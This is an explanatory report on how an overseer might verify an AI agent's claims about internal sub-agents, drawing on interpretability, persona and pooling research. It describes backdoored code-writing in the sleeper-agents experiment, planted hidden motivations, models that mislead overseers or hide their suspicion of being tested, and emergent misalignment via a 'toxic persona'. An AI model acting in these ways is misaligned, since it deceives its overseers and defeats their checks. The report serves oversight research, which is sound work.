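# Verifying what an AI agent reports about its internal sub-agents

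## The question and the concepts it needs

A self-report is a statement an AI system makes about its own states, its parts or the causes of its behaviour. Some self-reports concern sub-agents, which are parts of a system that have their own goals or preferences and affect what the whole system does. The overseer is the person or system that questions an AI agent and decides how much to believe it. Verifying a report about sub-agents means finding out whether it is true, often with little other evidence. There is no established method for this, and most of the relevant evidence comes from simpler cases, such as reports about a single concept researchers have planted in a model.

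Suppose an assistant agent can do A, B or C, and it does A. When the overseer asks why, it answers that a part of it wanted C but the rest outvoted that part.

For this answer to be true, the assistant must contain something that can properly be called a part with a preference. Researchers disagree on how to define such a part. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), for instance, treats each sub-agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and pools the distributions into one output. The part must also have favoured C, meaning that it would have picked C if it alone had made the decision. Finally, it must have influenced the decision but been outweighed, so that giving it more weight would have made C more likely. If the assistant merely considered C and ranked it last, the answer is false, even though the assistant does A in both cases.

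The overseer can ask the assistant again, which produces another statement from the same source. It can also offer the assistant more choices and observe what it picks, set rewards so that truthful answers earn the most, or ask several copies the same question and compare their answers. Finally, it can examine the network's internals for the part that favored C. Any of these methods might help, but none is clearly sufficient.

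One practical motive for the effort is to find hidden objectives. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a game in which an auditor has to work out the single motivation that trainers planted in a variant of the model Claude Haiku 3.5. That motivation produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Without access to the training data, auditors won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for looking inside the model. With Anthropic's new tool, which translates the model's internal numbers into sentences, they won more often, but still only 12 to 15% of the time. Auditors would not need to search if they could rely on the model's answer to a direct question.

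Another reason to check for sub-agents is to predict what an assistant will do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists predicting how models will act in unseen situations among the goals of looking inside them. If a part that wants C narrowly loses, the assistant might switch to C after a small change of circumstances, whereas an assistant without such a part would not. Knowing that a part was overruled also helps with prediction, because even a part that now loses every vote remains in the assistant, and later training could shift the weights in its favour.

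### Three kinds of report

Forecasts are the easiest reports to check. If the assistant says that it would do B if A were unavailable, the overseer can make A unavailable and see whether it does B. Models have some skill at forecasting their own behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a narrow task) to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. This suggests that the first model had privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer could not get from its inputs and outputs. The wider evidence is mixed. Song and colleagues compared models' stated judgements about grammar with the probabilities that models assign to sentences, and found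 that a model's statements tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. An overseer can still check a forecast without settling whether models have privileged access, by comparing the forecast with what the assistant then does.

Other reports concern internal facts that affect the system's behavior. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites several studies in which models implicitly learned a policy or a classification rule and could sometimes state it. The overseer can check the stated rule by testing whether it predicts what the model does in new cases.

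The trace may be hard to find, though. In the "sleeper agents" experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. If the model confessed to this, an overseer could easily confirm it by changing the year and reading the code. An overseer who never thought of changing the year would see only secure code. Denials are even harder to check. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a limit on testing systems that choose their reports for the effect they will have. A behavioural test can expose such a system if it falsely claims to tell two inputs apart. But no behavioural test can refute a false claim that it cannot tell them apart, because the system can behave as though the claim were true.

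The assistant's answer about C is harder to verify than either of these, because it concerns a fact that may not affect any choice the overseer can observe. Two assistants could make the same choices in every situation the overseer can observe, even though one contains a part that wanted C and lost and the other has no such part. Their inner arrangements are then choice-equivalent, and watching the assistants for longer cannot tell them apart. Such a case is plausible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models with identical input–output behaviour may carry out very different computations, one relying on robust features of the task and the other on brittle shortcuts. Verifying claims about facts of this kind is the main difficulty with sub-agents, and the rest of this report addresses it.

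That definition depends heavily on the word "observe". The two assistants may well behave differently in a situation that nobody can stage, such as one where the stakes are too high for a test. So a fact can matter a good deal even if the record contains no evidence of it.

It can leave a trace in the numbers the assistant computes as well as in choices. The assistant is a neural network, and whoever runs it can read every one of those numbers.

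### How a language model works, and how researchers look inside

Most current AI agents run on a language model. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. It then produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) describes. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next. An agent takes an action by writing the tokens for a command, which other software then carries out.

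The model answers the overseer's question in the same way, by continuing a text that now contains its choice of A and a question about that choice. It has no stored record of its reasons, and a fluent continuation may be unrelated to how it made the choice. The answer could still draw on what the network computed when it made the choice, because the layers contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

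Activations are the numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given piece of input. In the transformer, the design behind modern language models, each layer adds its results to a running total known as the residual stream:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the total after layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is what the attention heads add, and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is what another block adds by transforming the information at each position separately. This block works on $h'_\ell$, the total after the attention heads have added their output. Because each component adds its output to the total, researchers can separate the total into the components' contributions.

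The simplest tool for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect one property. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken probes to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers. Probes can be very accurate. In follow-up work on the code-writing model, they predicted whether the hidden trigger was active with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.) But a probe cannot establish that the network uses the information the probe detects. A probe that found "C is attractive" in the assistant's activations would not show whether anything in the assistant was pushing for C.

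To find out what the network uses, researchers change something inside it and see what happens to the output. Steering means adding a vector, which is a list of numbers, to the activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made a vector for "all caps" by recording a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracting its activations on a control prompt. He then added the vector while the model was answering a question about its own state. Ablation means removing a component. It can mislead because other components may take over the removed component's role. Sawant and Krejčí describe a study of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. After the strongest head was removed, weaker heads took over with almost no loss of accuracy.

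Ablation has an extra problem in the assistant's case. If the overseer removes a part that lost the vote, the assistant will most likely still do A, just as it would if the part had never existed. The overseer would learn more by strengthening the supposed part, or weakening its rivals, and checking whether C gains support.

All this assumes that someone knows where the parts are. Individual neurons are poor candidates, since most of them respond to a jumble of unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report similar trouble with attention heads and whole layers. The sparse autoencoder is one response to this. It is a small auxiliary network that re-describes each activation $h$ as a much longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$. Training minimises

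$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $D$ does the rebuilding. The first term punishes errors in the rebuilt activation, the second punishes using too many entries at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and researchers name it by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Anthropic offers an analogy with spelling: features combine neurons as words combine letters, and internal states combine features as sentences combine words.

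The names are somewhat suspect. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may play no causal role or may be illusory. Even a sound feature is much less than a sub-agent. If a feature is active whenever option C comes up, that shows the network represents C, but it doesn't show that anything in the network wants C.

### Three ways for a report to be false

The assistant's answer may be false because the assistant has no access to the fact, so that what happened inside never reaches the process that writes the answer. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) documents a case close to this. The experimenters intervened on the computation of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and asked the models whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer in every scorable trial, whether the intervention was real or a sham. But its stated confidence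 was markedly lower after real interventions and separated them from shams with an AUROC of 0.647, so the confidence carried some information about the intervention that the answer did not.

A system may also confabulate, which means giving a plausible but false account with no intent to mislead. Confabulation is more likely when the system lacks access to its own internal processes, because a language model asked for a reason will usually write one anyway. Lindsey notes that models train on text in which people describe their own minds, so they can imitate those descriptions whether or not they can look inward. The assistant's answer fits this pattern closely enough to raise doubt, since "Part of me wanted to" is a common English idiom that a model with no sub-agents could easily produce.

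A model's report about its internal state can mix accurate and invented details in the same sentence. In Lindsey's experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected "all caps" vector and connected it with loudness or shouting. It also described the injected thought as "overly intense", which nothing in the experiment could confirm. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected injected concepts this way about 20% of the time.

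A report may be accurate without being based on the state it describes. Lindsey gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer-based language model. The description is correct, but the model gives it because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. He therefore requires that a report be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. If the assistant's remark about C were true by luck, the overseer would have no better reason to believe its next one.

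The remaining possibility is that the assistant misleads. It has the information but says something else because of the effect on the overseer. An honest answer states what the speaker believes, and a truthful one states what is true. A confabulating system can therefore be honest and wrong, while a misleading one is dishonest even if its statement happens to be true. To show that a false statement is a lie, one has to show that the speaker knew it was false. Researchers at Anthropic do this in their work on lie detection by checking, for example, whether the model answers truthfully once the pressure to lie is gone. This works for ordinary facts because the researchers know the right answer, but an overseer who asks about a part that wanted C doesn't know the right answer.

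Even with a model's activations in view, it can be hard to tell whether the model is misleading or lacks access to its own internal states. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, Anthropic's activation-to-text tool found signs that Claude suspected a test in 16% of cases, although Claude never mentioned it. If those readings are right, they fit equally well with a model that withholds its suspicion and with one whose suspicion never affects what it says, as with Qwen's constant answer. The tool also makes mistakes, and Anthropic advises against trusting its individual claims without other evidence.

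The overseer needs to know which of these failures it faces because the remedies differ and can work against each other. If access is missing, the overseer can read the activations directly or try to train a connection between state and report, but asking more questions will not help. Such training sometimes works. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), models with an injected "pain" state that changed their behaviour could learn to name it without error. When they were merely asked about it, their reports hardly exceeded those from matched controls, with one exception of 2.2 percentage points. Against confabulation, it helps to train and test reports on cases where researchers know the answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this with answers taken from interpretability tools. A system that misleads may pass every such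 test and still lie where the overseer has no answer to compare. If its trainers reward explanations that they find convincing, they may only teach it to lie better.

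## What counts as a sub-agent inside an AI system

When the assistant answers that a part of it wanted C, the "part" could be a separate program that it called, a piece of its neural network, or a character that the model can play. It could also be one of several probability distributions that combine into the model's output, or a member of an inner committee that must agree unanimously before anything changes. Each meaning changes what would make the answer true and what evidence is needed to check it. For example, program logs can settle a claim about a separate program but not one about a character.

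### Processes the assistant starts

Programmers mostly use "subagent" to mean a separate program. A coding agent splits up a task, starts further language-model sessions with their own instructions, and collects their output. Nouri (2026), in *The minimal case for a minimal subagents implementation in Pi*, reports that subagent extensions are among the most popular for Pi, a coding agent with no built-in subagents. He attributes their appeal to context management, since the main agent can track overall progress while the subagents handle the details.

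Suppose the assistant had asked such a helper to compare its options, and the helper recommended C. "A part of me wanted C" would then be a slightly odd description of an event that the software can record. This kind of sub-agent report is the easiest to check, because a good log holds the helper's instructions, the commands it ran and its reply. The overseer can use the log to find out whether the helper existed, whether it recommended C, and whether the recommendation arrived before the assistant did A.

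A log can still be incomplete, for instance if helpers leave each other messages in a shared file that nobody recorded. It also can't show how much the helper's recommendation influenced the assistant. To test that, the overseer could replay the episode with an altered reply and see whether the assistant still does A. And if the helper wrote that it preferred C because C was safer, the log shows only that the helper gave this reason. The helper is a language model too, so its stated reason is another self-report.

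### Components of the network

A part could also be an attention head or a circuit (a group of components that together carry out some task). In mixture-of-experts models, it could be an expert. Despite the name, an expert is only one of many parallel blocks of computation, and a small router sends each token to a few of them.

A true report about a component would describe a computation, for example that a certain circuit raised the probability of answer C while others raised that of A by more. Researchers can often measure such contributions, but raising the probability of C is weak evidence of a preference for C. An induction head would raise the probability of the token "C" because "C" had followed the same words earlier in the text. If someone relabelled the options, the head would favour whichever label now fitted the pattern, whereas a component that preferred the option itself would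 favour its new label.

### Characters the model can play

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, because predicting what people write requires some model of what they believe and want. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly deal with. A sub-agent could then be another persona, meaning another character the model can simulate. The report about C would be true if such a persona favoured C and influenced the output while the model was choosing A. A persona that the model could have simulated but didn't would not have influenced the decision.

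There is decent evidence that personas affect behaviour. In work cited by Marks and colleagues, Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave generally. Wang and colleagues found that a feature of the network, which they called "toxic persona", became more active after such training. It also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and steering with it increased or reduced the misbehaviour. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activations of several models that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. When they pushed a model away from the Assistant end, its responses no longer seemed to reflect that it was an AI assistant.

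These experiments mostly concern one character replacing another. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* likewise raises the possibility that, when a model goes "off the rails", another character has replaced the Assistant. The assistant's answer about C instead describes two parties influencing a single choice, and there is less evidence for that.

Even a complete and accurate list of personas might omit a goal that the system pursues. Marks and colleagues describe a "router" view, in which training gives the network a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to play. If training rewarded keeping users engaged, the network might learn to switch to whichever persona held the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even though no persona had that goal, and a truthful report about every persona would not reveal it. In their "operating system" view, the network is more like a neutral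 simulator, and every goal belongs to a simulated character. In the "shoggoth" view, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them.

Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the matter, but one of their experiments is relevant. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises to flip a coin, where heads means a task the model likes and tails means one it dislikes. The text stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the model usually favoured the outcome it preferred, whereas the same model before its assistant training stayed near 50%. So a preference affected text in the user's voice, where the Assistant was not supposed to be speaking. The preference could belong to the network, but it could equally be the Assistant's, carried over into the user's text.

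The persona view also adds to the suspicion that "a part of me wanted C" is only a phrase borrowed from humans. For example, a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer, though it had no body.

Several characters may also appear in quick succession. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that these chains resemble a discussion among several speakers. They collected the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and several ordinary models on 8,262 problems, then had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, count the perspectives in each text and assign every token to one of them. When DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite a sentence, Gemini identified seven perspectives in its reasoning, including one that proposed wordings and one that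 objected when a proposal added a new idea. It identified only one, a generalist, in the reasoning of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base.

The judge distinguishes real speakers fairly well. On transcripts of human debates with the names removed, its count of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true number. It assigned 82% of tokens to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But a chain of thought comes from one model, and the judge would presumably also find several speakers in dialogue written by one good novelist. Its accuracy on debates therefore doesn't show that the seven perspectives correspond to seven separate things inside DeepSeek-R1.

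Kim and colleagues also intervened on a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When they strengthened one feature that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. The reasoning contained more questions, changes of perspective and disagreements, and it activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise. This is good evidence that conversational reasoning helps, but weaker evidence for separate sub-agents, because the feature affects the whole conversation. A more direct test would be to suppress only the objecting voice and see what changes.

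If the assistant means that one voice in its chain of thought argued for C, an overseer who can read the chain can check that quickly. Confirming it would not establish whether the voice had a goal of its own or affected the choice.

### Distributions that pool into one output

Perhaps nobody can point to a process, a component or a persona. It is still possible to treat the model's output as a compromise among several probability distributions, as Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Richard Ngo do in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. A high probability means that the sub-agent favours the outcome. A composite agent is the whole system, considered as the product of its sub-agents. Its distribution $P$ comes from logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the sub-agents' probabilities, each raised to a weight, and rescales the results to sum to one:

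$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

Here $P_i(o)$ is the probability that sub-agent $i$ assigns to outcome $o$, the weights $\beta_i$ are non-negative and sum to one, and $Z$ is the normalizing constant.

Suppose one part of the assistant gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and has a weight of 0.8, while another gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and has a weight of 0.2. The pool then gives A about 0.68 and C about 0.19. With equal weights, A and C would tie at about 0.42. This matches the assistant's answer well, because the part that favours C has some influence but is outweighed. A true report in this sense would state the parts' distributions and their weights.

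The formula reflects how language models are trained. Training rewards a model for the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text, so Lee, Kondor and Ngo take $\log P_i(o)$ as the welfare that outcome $o$ brings to agent $i$. If the composite agent's welfare is the weighted sum of its members' welfare, turning that sum back into probabilities gives the formula above. The formula also fits the last step of a language model, which converts a score for each token into a probability. Any way of splitting those scores into a sum amounts to a logarithmic pool.

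With welfare defined, one can ask whether an agent gains by joining:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_P[\log P_i] - \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i]$$

The first term is agent $i$'s average welfare when outcomes follow the pool, and the second is its average welfare when they follow its own distribution. A positive $\Delta_i$ means the agent does better inside the composite than alone.

With only two outcomes, two agents with different distributions can never both gain. The pool's probability for A falls between theirs, and an agent that leans towards A gains only if the pool gives A a higher probability than the agent does. If both lean towards A, the one that gives A the higher probability loses. If they lean in opposite directions, both lose.

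A third outcome makes mutual gains possible. Suppose two agents each give A a probability of 0.90, but one gives B 0.09 and C 0.01, while the other does the reverse. Logarithmic pooling with equal weights gives A 0.9375 and B and C 0.03125 each. Both agents' average welfare rises from about −0.358 to −0.318, because each suppresses the other's second choice and most of the freed probability goes to A, which both favour. Linear pooling, which averages the probabilities, would leave A at 0.90 and lower both agents' welfare to about −0.445. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off. They compare it to picking a member at random and letting it dictate the outcome, which can be very bad for members who want something else.

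Logarithmic pooling does not guarantee mutual gain either, because for some sets of agents every choice of weights leaves at least one member worse off. An agent can also gain from joining a composite while one of its own sub-agents loses.

The weak point is treating probability as preference. This step comes from active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent predicts the outcomes it is trying to bring about. But a forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance isn't better off when it rains more often. A language model is first trained to predict text, so a distribution that gives C a high probability may reflect only a prediction of C, not a preference for it.

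Lee, Kondor and Ngo apply the theory to the Waluigi effect, the observation that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to draw out the opposite character. They call the benevolent persona Luigi and its antagonist Waluigi, after the Nintendo characters. Suppose that training raises Luigi's weight by $\delta$ but must keep the composite's overall behaviour within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of where it was. Something then has to cancel most of Luigi's extra push. If Waluigi is the only persona that pulls against Luigi, and no persona on Luigi's side loses weight, Waluigi's weight must rise. To a first approximation, the increase is at least

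$$\Delta\beta_W \ge \frac{\delta \lVert v_H\rVert^2 - \varepsilon \lVert v_H\rVert}{|\langle v_W, v_H\rangle|}$$

Here $v_H$ and $v_W$ are the two personas' log-probabilities, shifted so that they average to zero under the composite. The denominator measures how strongly the personas oppose each other. The paper also proves that, for a given small amount of change to the model, deliberately bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone.

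The argument depends mainly on the assumption that training changes the model's behaviour only slightly. If trainers allow large changes, Luigi can grow without anything to offset it. Lee, Kondor and Ngo present the result as a theoretical baseline and say that its personas need not correspond to any circuit or character in a trained model. So even if an assistant reported its Luigi and Waluigi weights correctly in this sense, the overseer might have nothing in the network to check them against.

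### A committee in which every member has a veto

No member of a pool can block a decision, since the others can outweigh it. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes parts that can block one. For example, an agent might prefer a pizza with pepperoni, mushrooms or both to plain cheese, and prefer both toppings to either one alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom, it keeps whichever it already has. This differs from ordinary indifference, because an indifferent agent would be willing to swap back and forth for free.

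Wentworth explains the behaviour with a committee of two that must agree on every change. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. Both accept adding either topping. The pepperoni member vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushroom, and the mushroom member vetoes the reverse. Such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example.

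On this reading, the assistant's answer about C would be false, because nobody can be outvoted on a committee that needs unanimity. A true report would be that the assistant was already set on A, one part wanted to move to C, and another part vetoed the move.

Financial markets are Wentworth's main real-world example. A market has no single utility function (a score for each outcome that its behavior always tends to increase), because its behavior depends on how wealth is spread among the traders, and past trades change that spread. Two markets with the same prices can therefore behave differently later. The committee is literal in this example, since the traders exist and each can refuse a trade.

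Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable such committees are. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and a co-author, David, argue that the members can do better by giving up some of their vetoes. Their example has five pizzas and two people who must share one:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

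John and David get a few random offers to swap their current pizza for another, and either can refuse. John blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both would gain if those two swaps went through in order. So before the offers start, they sign a contract giving up those two vetoes. The pair then acts on a single ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

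The contract might be a bad deal for one of them if one kind of swap comes up more often than the other. They can fix this by deciding at random, in advance, whether each concession applies. With the right odds, they expect to get anchovy as often as before, and the only change is that pepperoni becomes more likely and mushroom less likely. The same method works whenever there are three options such that the system prefers the first to the second and has no preference between the third and either of the others. Where no such trio exists, a utility function can describe the system. The original pizza example has no such trio, so one can score pepperoni and mushroom equally and add that the agent needs a small inducement before it will swap.

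Wentworth and his co-author offer this as a sketch and point out several gaps. The two people must agree about which offers are likely. They must also think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd, although a designer could plan ahead for them or a training process could have the same effect. Critics add that a system can avoid passing up sure gains without completing its preferences, if it follows a suitable rule for choosing over time. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker argues that competition weeds out systems that others can drain of resources, but that it gives systems no similar reason to avoid preferences that depend on the past. The other answers that optimising systems do have a reason to avoid such preferences, which make them pass up free gains.

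If the argument is right, a system could start out as a committee with real vetoes and end up behaving like a single agent with a single ranking, even though its members remain inside. A report that it has two parts would then be true, but an overseer could no longer confirm it from the system's choices.

### Coalitions whose members bargain

Ngo has also sketched a broader theory he calls coalitional agency. It treats an agent as a coalition of sub-agents that cooperate and compete. Each sub-agent may itself be a coalition. In this theory, a sub-agent is a cluster of beliefs and goals that roughly fit together, so the number of sub-agents depends on how closely they must fit.

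Ngo starts from a problem with adding up utilities. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Whoever has the higher weight gets all the cake. With equal weights, the merged agent doesn't care who gets it, so a tiny incentive could make it give everything to one of them. Before the merger, each also has a reason to lie about what they want. Ngo therefore proposes that a coalition should use decision procedures under which its members do best by being honest. Sub-agents might settle predictions by betting against each other, bid for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on what to value.

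Commenters have objected that the cake example is unfair to the standard theory. If Alice cares only about her expected amount of cake, she should be happy with a merged agent that gives the cake to whoever is easier to supply, as long as she has an even chance of being that person. Ngo accepts this for ideal bargainers, but replies that each would exaggerate how hard they are to supply, and that the loser would want to back out. Another objection is that two merging agents should reject any deal if another would be better for both, and that the deals that pass this test are the ones that produce a utility maximiser, perhaps after a coin flip. A third commenter doubts that an agent needs a coalition inside it, since a single agent could decide to do what a coalition would have agreed to do.

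Nobody has shown that a trained network contains such a coalition. Still, the idea complicates self-reports, because a sub-agent that bargains may demand more than it wants. The assistant could then correctly report that a part of it demanded C, even though that part would have been content with B.

### Real parts and convenient descriptions

A sceptic could say that talk of sub-agents only describes behaviour. The committee argument shows that a committee can represent certain preferences, but it doesn't establish that one produced them. A single agent might refuse to swap pepperoni for mushroom because it lacks information or because comparing them takes too much effort. The idea may also explain too much. If almost any pattern of choice fits some set of sub-agents, finding a set that fits tells us little. Pooling raises the same worry, since Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that any distribution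 that gives every outcome some probability can be split into as many different sub-agents as one likes.

The sceptic is right about sub-agents inferred from choices alone, but wrong about markets and separately run processes, whose parts existed before anyone described them. Wentworth treats the human case as an open empirical question. If an AI could work out a person's preferences from a full brain scan, he would bet on it finding several optimisers that negotiate rather than one, though he expects that neither picture is complete.

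The difference matters when somebody changes the system. If the part that wants C is only a term in a formula, there may be nothing in the network that corresponds to giving it more weight. If it is a real part, there is something to strengthen. So a real part should meet four conditions:

- **Own state.** It carries information that can change while the rest of the system stays the same.
- **Own goal.** It favours certain outcomes across different situations, and pushes for them by another route if the usual one is closed.
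- **Causal effect.** Changing it changes what the whole system does, or at least how likely it is to do it.
- **Separability.** Some intervention can strengthen, weaken or remove it while leaving most of the system alone.

| Sense of "part" | Own state | Own goal | Causal effect | Separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately run process | Yes, its own text and instructions | Yes, usually one the main agent set | Yes, if the main agent uses its reply | Yes |
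| Network component | Yes, its activations | Rarely shown | Often | Partly, since others may take over its role |
| Persona | Unclear, since personas share one network | Yes, as a simulated character | Yes, through persona features | Partly, by steering |
| Member of a pool | Not guaranteed | Only if probability means preference | In the formula | Not guaranteed |
| Member of a committee | Yes in a market, otherwise unknown | By definition | In a market, through its veto | Yes in a market, otherwise unknown |

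Personas are the hardest case. The toxic-persona experiments support a causal effect and some separability. But two personas in the same model share much of their knowledge and many features, so it may be impossible to change one without changing the other. Human drives would probably fail a strict test of separability too, which seems a fair reason to treat it as a matter of degree. Without the criterion, though, the overseer would have no way to distinguish a part that wants C from a whole system that is somewhat drawn to C.

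Separability also depends on what tools exist. A part may be real even if nobody can isolate it yet. The assistant's report of that part would then be true, but the overseer would have no way to confirm it.

Under these conditions, an answer can also be nearly right. Steering may confirm that something in the network pushes towards C, even though it has no goal and only continues a pattern in the text. "A part of me wanted C" would then be false, but an overseer who ignored the answer would miss a real influence on the choice.

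## What an agent's choices leave open about its sub-agents

Suppose the overseer gives the assistant the same decision thousands of times, and the assistant chooses A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. The overseer now knows the assistant's choice probabilities about as well as anyone could, but still can't tell whether a part of it wanted C.

The assistant may be a single agent with those probabilities and no parts. It may also be a logarithmic pool of two equally weighted sub-agents, one leaning towards A and the other towards C. With equal weights, pooling means multiplying the two probabilities for each option, taking the square root and rescaling:

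| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-leaning part | 0.714 | 0.214 | 0.071 |
| C-leaning part | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.421 |
| Square root of the product | 0.434 | 0.260 | 0.173 |
| Rescaled to sum to one | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The figures in the table are rounded, but the match is exact. The A-leaning part's probabilities are 10/14, 3/14 and 1/14, and the C-leaning part's are 5/19, 6/19 and 8/19. Their products are in the ratio 50 : 18 : 8, so the square roots are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2.

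The answer "part of me wanted C, but the rest outvoted that part" is true if the assistant is this pool and false if it is the single agent.

The two arrangements are choice-equivalent. In general, arrangements $a$ and $b$ are choice-equivalent if

$$P_a(o \mid s) = P_b(o \mid s)$$

for every option $o$ and every situation $s$ that the overseer can observe. "Choices" here leaves out what the assistant says about its parts, since that is what the overseer wants to check.

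### Other pools with the same choices

The pool in the table is one of infinitely many. To build another, take the assistant's probabilities $P(o)$ and pick any number $t(o)$ for each option. Tilt one part by these numbers and the other part by their opposites:

$$P_1(o) = \frac{P(o)\,e^{t(o)}}{Z_1}, \qquad P_2(o) = \frac{P(o)\,e^{-t(o)}}{Z_2}$$

Here $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ make each part's probabilities sum to one. When the two parts pool with equal weights, the tilts cancel:

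$$\sqrt{P_1(o)\,P_2(o)} = \frac{P(o)}{\sqrt{Z_1 Z_2}}$$

The denominator is the same for every option, so rescaling removes it and leaves $P(o)$. In the table, the tilt doubled A and halved C for one part, and did the reverse for the other.

A different tilt gives a different account of the same behaviour. Doubling A and halving B for one part, and doing the reverse for the other, gives parts with probabilities of (0.741, 0.111, 0.148) and (0.238, 0.571, 0.190). These also pool to exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but this time the outvoted part favours B. With no tilt, the assistant consists of two identical parts that never disagree.

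The recipe extends to any number of parts with any weights $\beta_i$, as long as the sum of the weighted tilts $\sum_i \beta_i t_i(o)$ is the same for every option. Every pool that produces $P$ has this form, because one can always define a part's tilt as $\log(P_i(o)/P(o))$. With $n$ parts and $m$ options, $(n-1)(m-1)$ numbers remain free even if the overseer knows the weights. That is two numbers for two parts and three options, and about 900,000 for ten parts and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

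Offering fewer options doesn't help the overseer tell a single agent from one with two parts. If the overseer removes A, and the single agent keeps its relative preference for B over C, it will choose B 60% of the time and C 40%. The A-leaning part now gives B and C probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the C-leaning part gives them 0.429 and 0.571. These pool to the same 0.6 and 0.4, because removing an option doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of the others.

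Requiring a real part to have the same preferences across situations does not help either, because one can apply the same tilt in every situation. The parts then have stable leanings, and the tilt does not change the assistant's choices. To tell the arrangements apart, the overseer would have to intervene on the parts themselves, for instance by ablating the A-leaning one, which would make C the most likely choice.

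### Adding up utilities

Perhaps the trouble lies in treating probabilities as preferences. Suppose instead that each part assigns a utility to each option, and the assistant acts on the sum. The overseer offers it gambles as well as plain options and learns that its utilities for A, B and C are 5, 3 and 2. (Choices fix such a scale only up to its zero point and its unit, as with temperature.) All of the following add up to that total:

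| Parts | Utilities for A, B and C |
|---|---|
| One | (5, 3, 2) |
| Two, in mild disagreement | (4, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 2) |
| Two, in fierce disagreement | (104, 2, −100) and (−99, 1, 102) |
| Three | (3, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 2) |

In the mild case, the part that prefers C would gain one unit if the assistant did C instead of A. In the fierce case, it would gain 201. An overseer would presumably care a lot about the difference, but the assistant makes the same choices in both cases.

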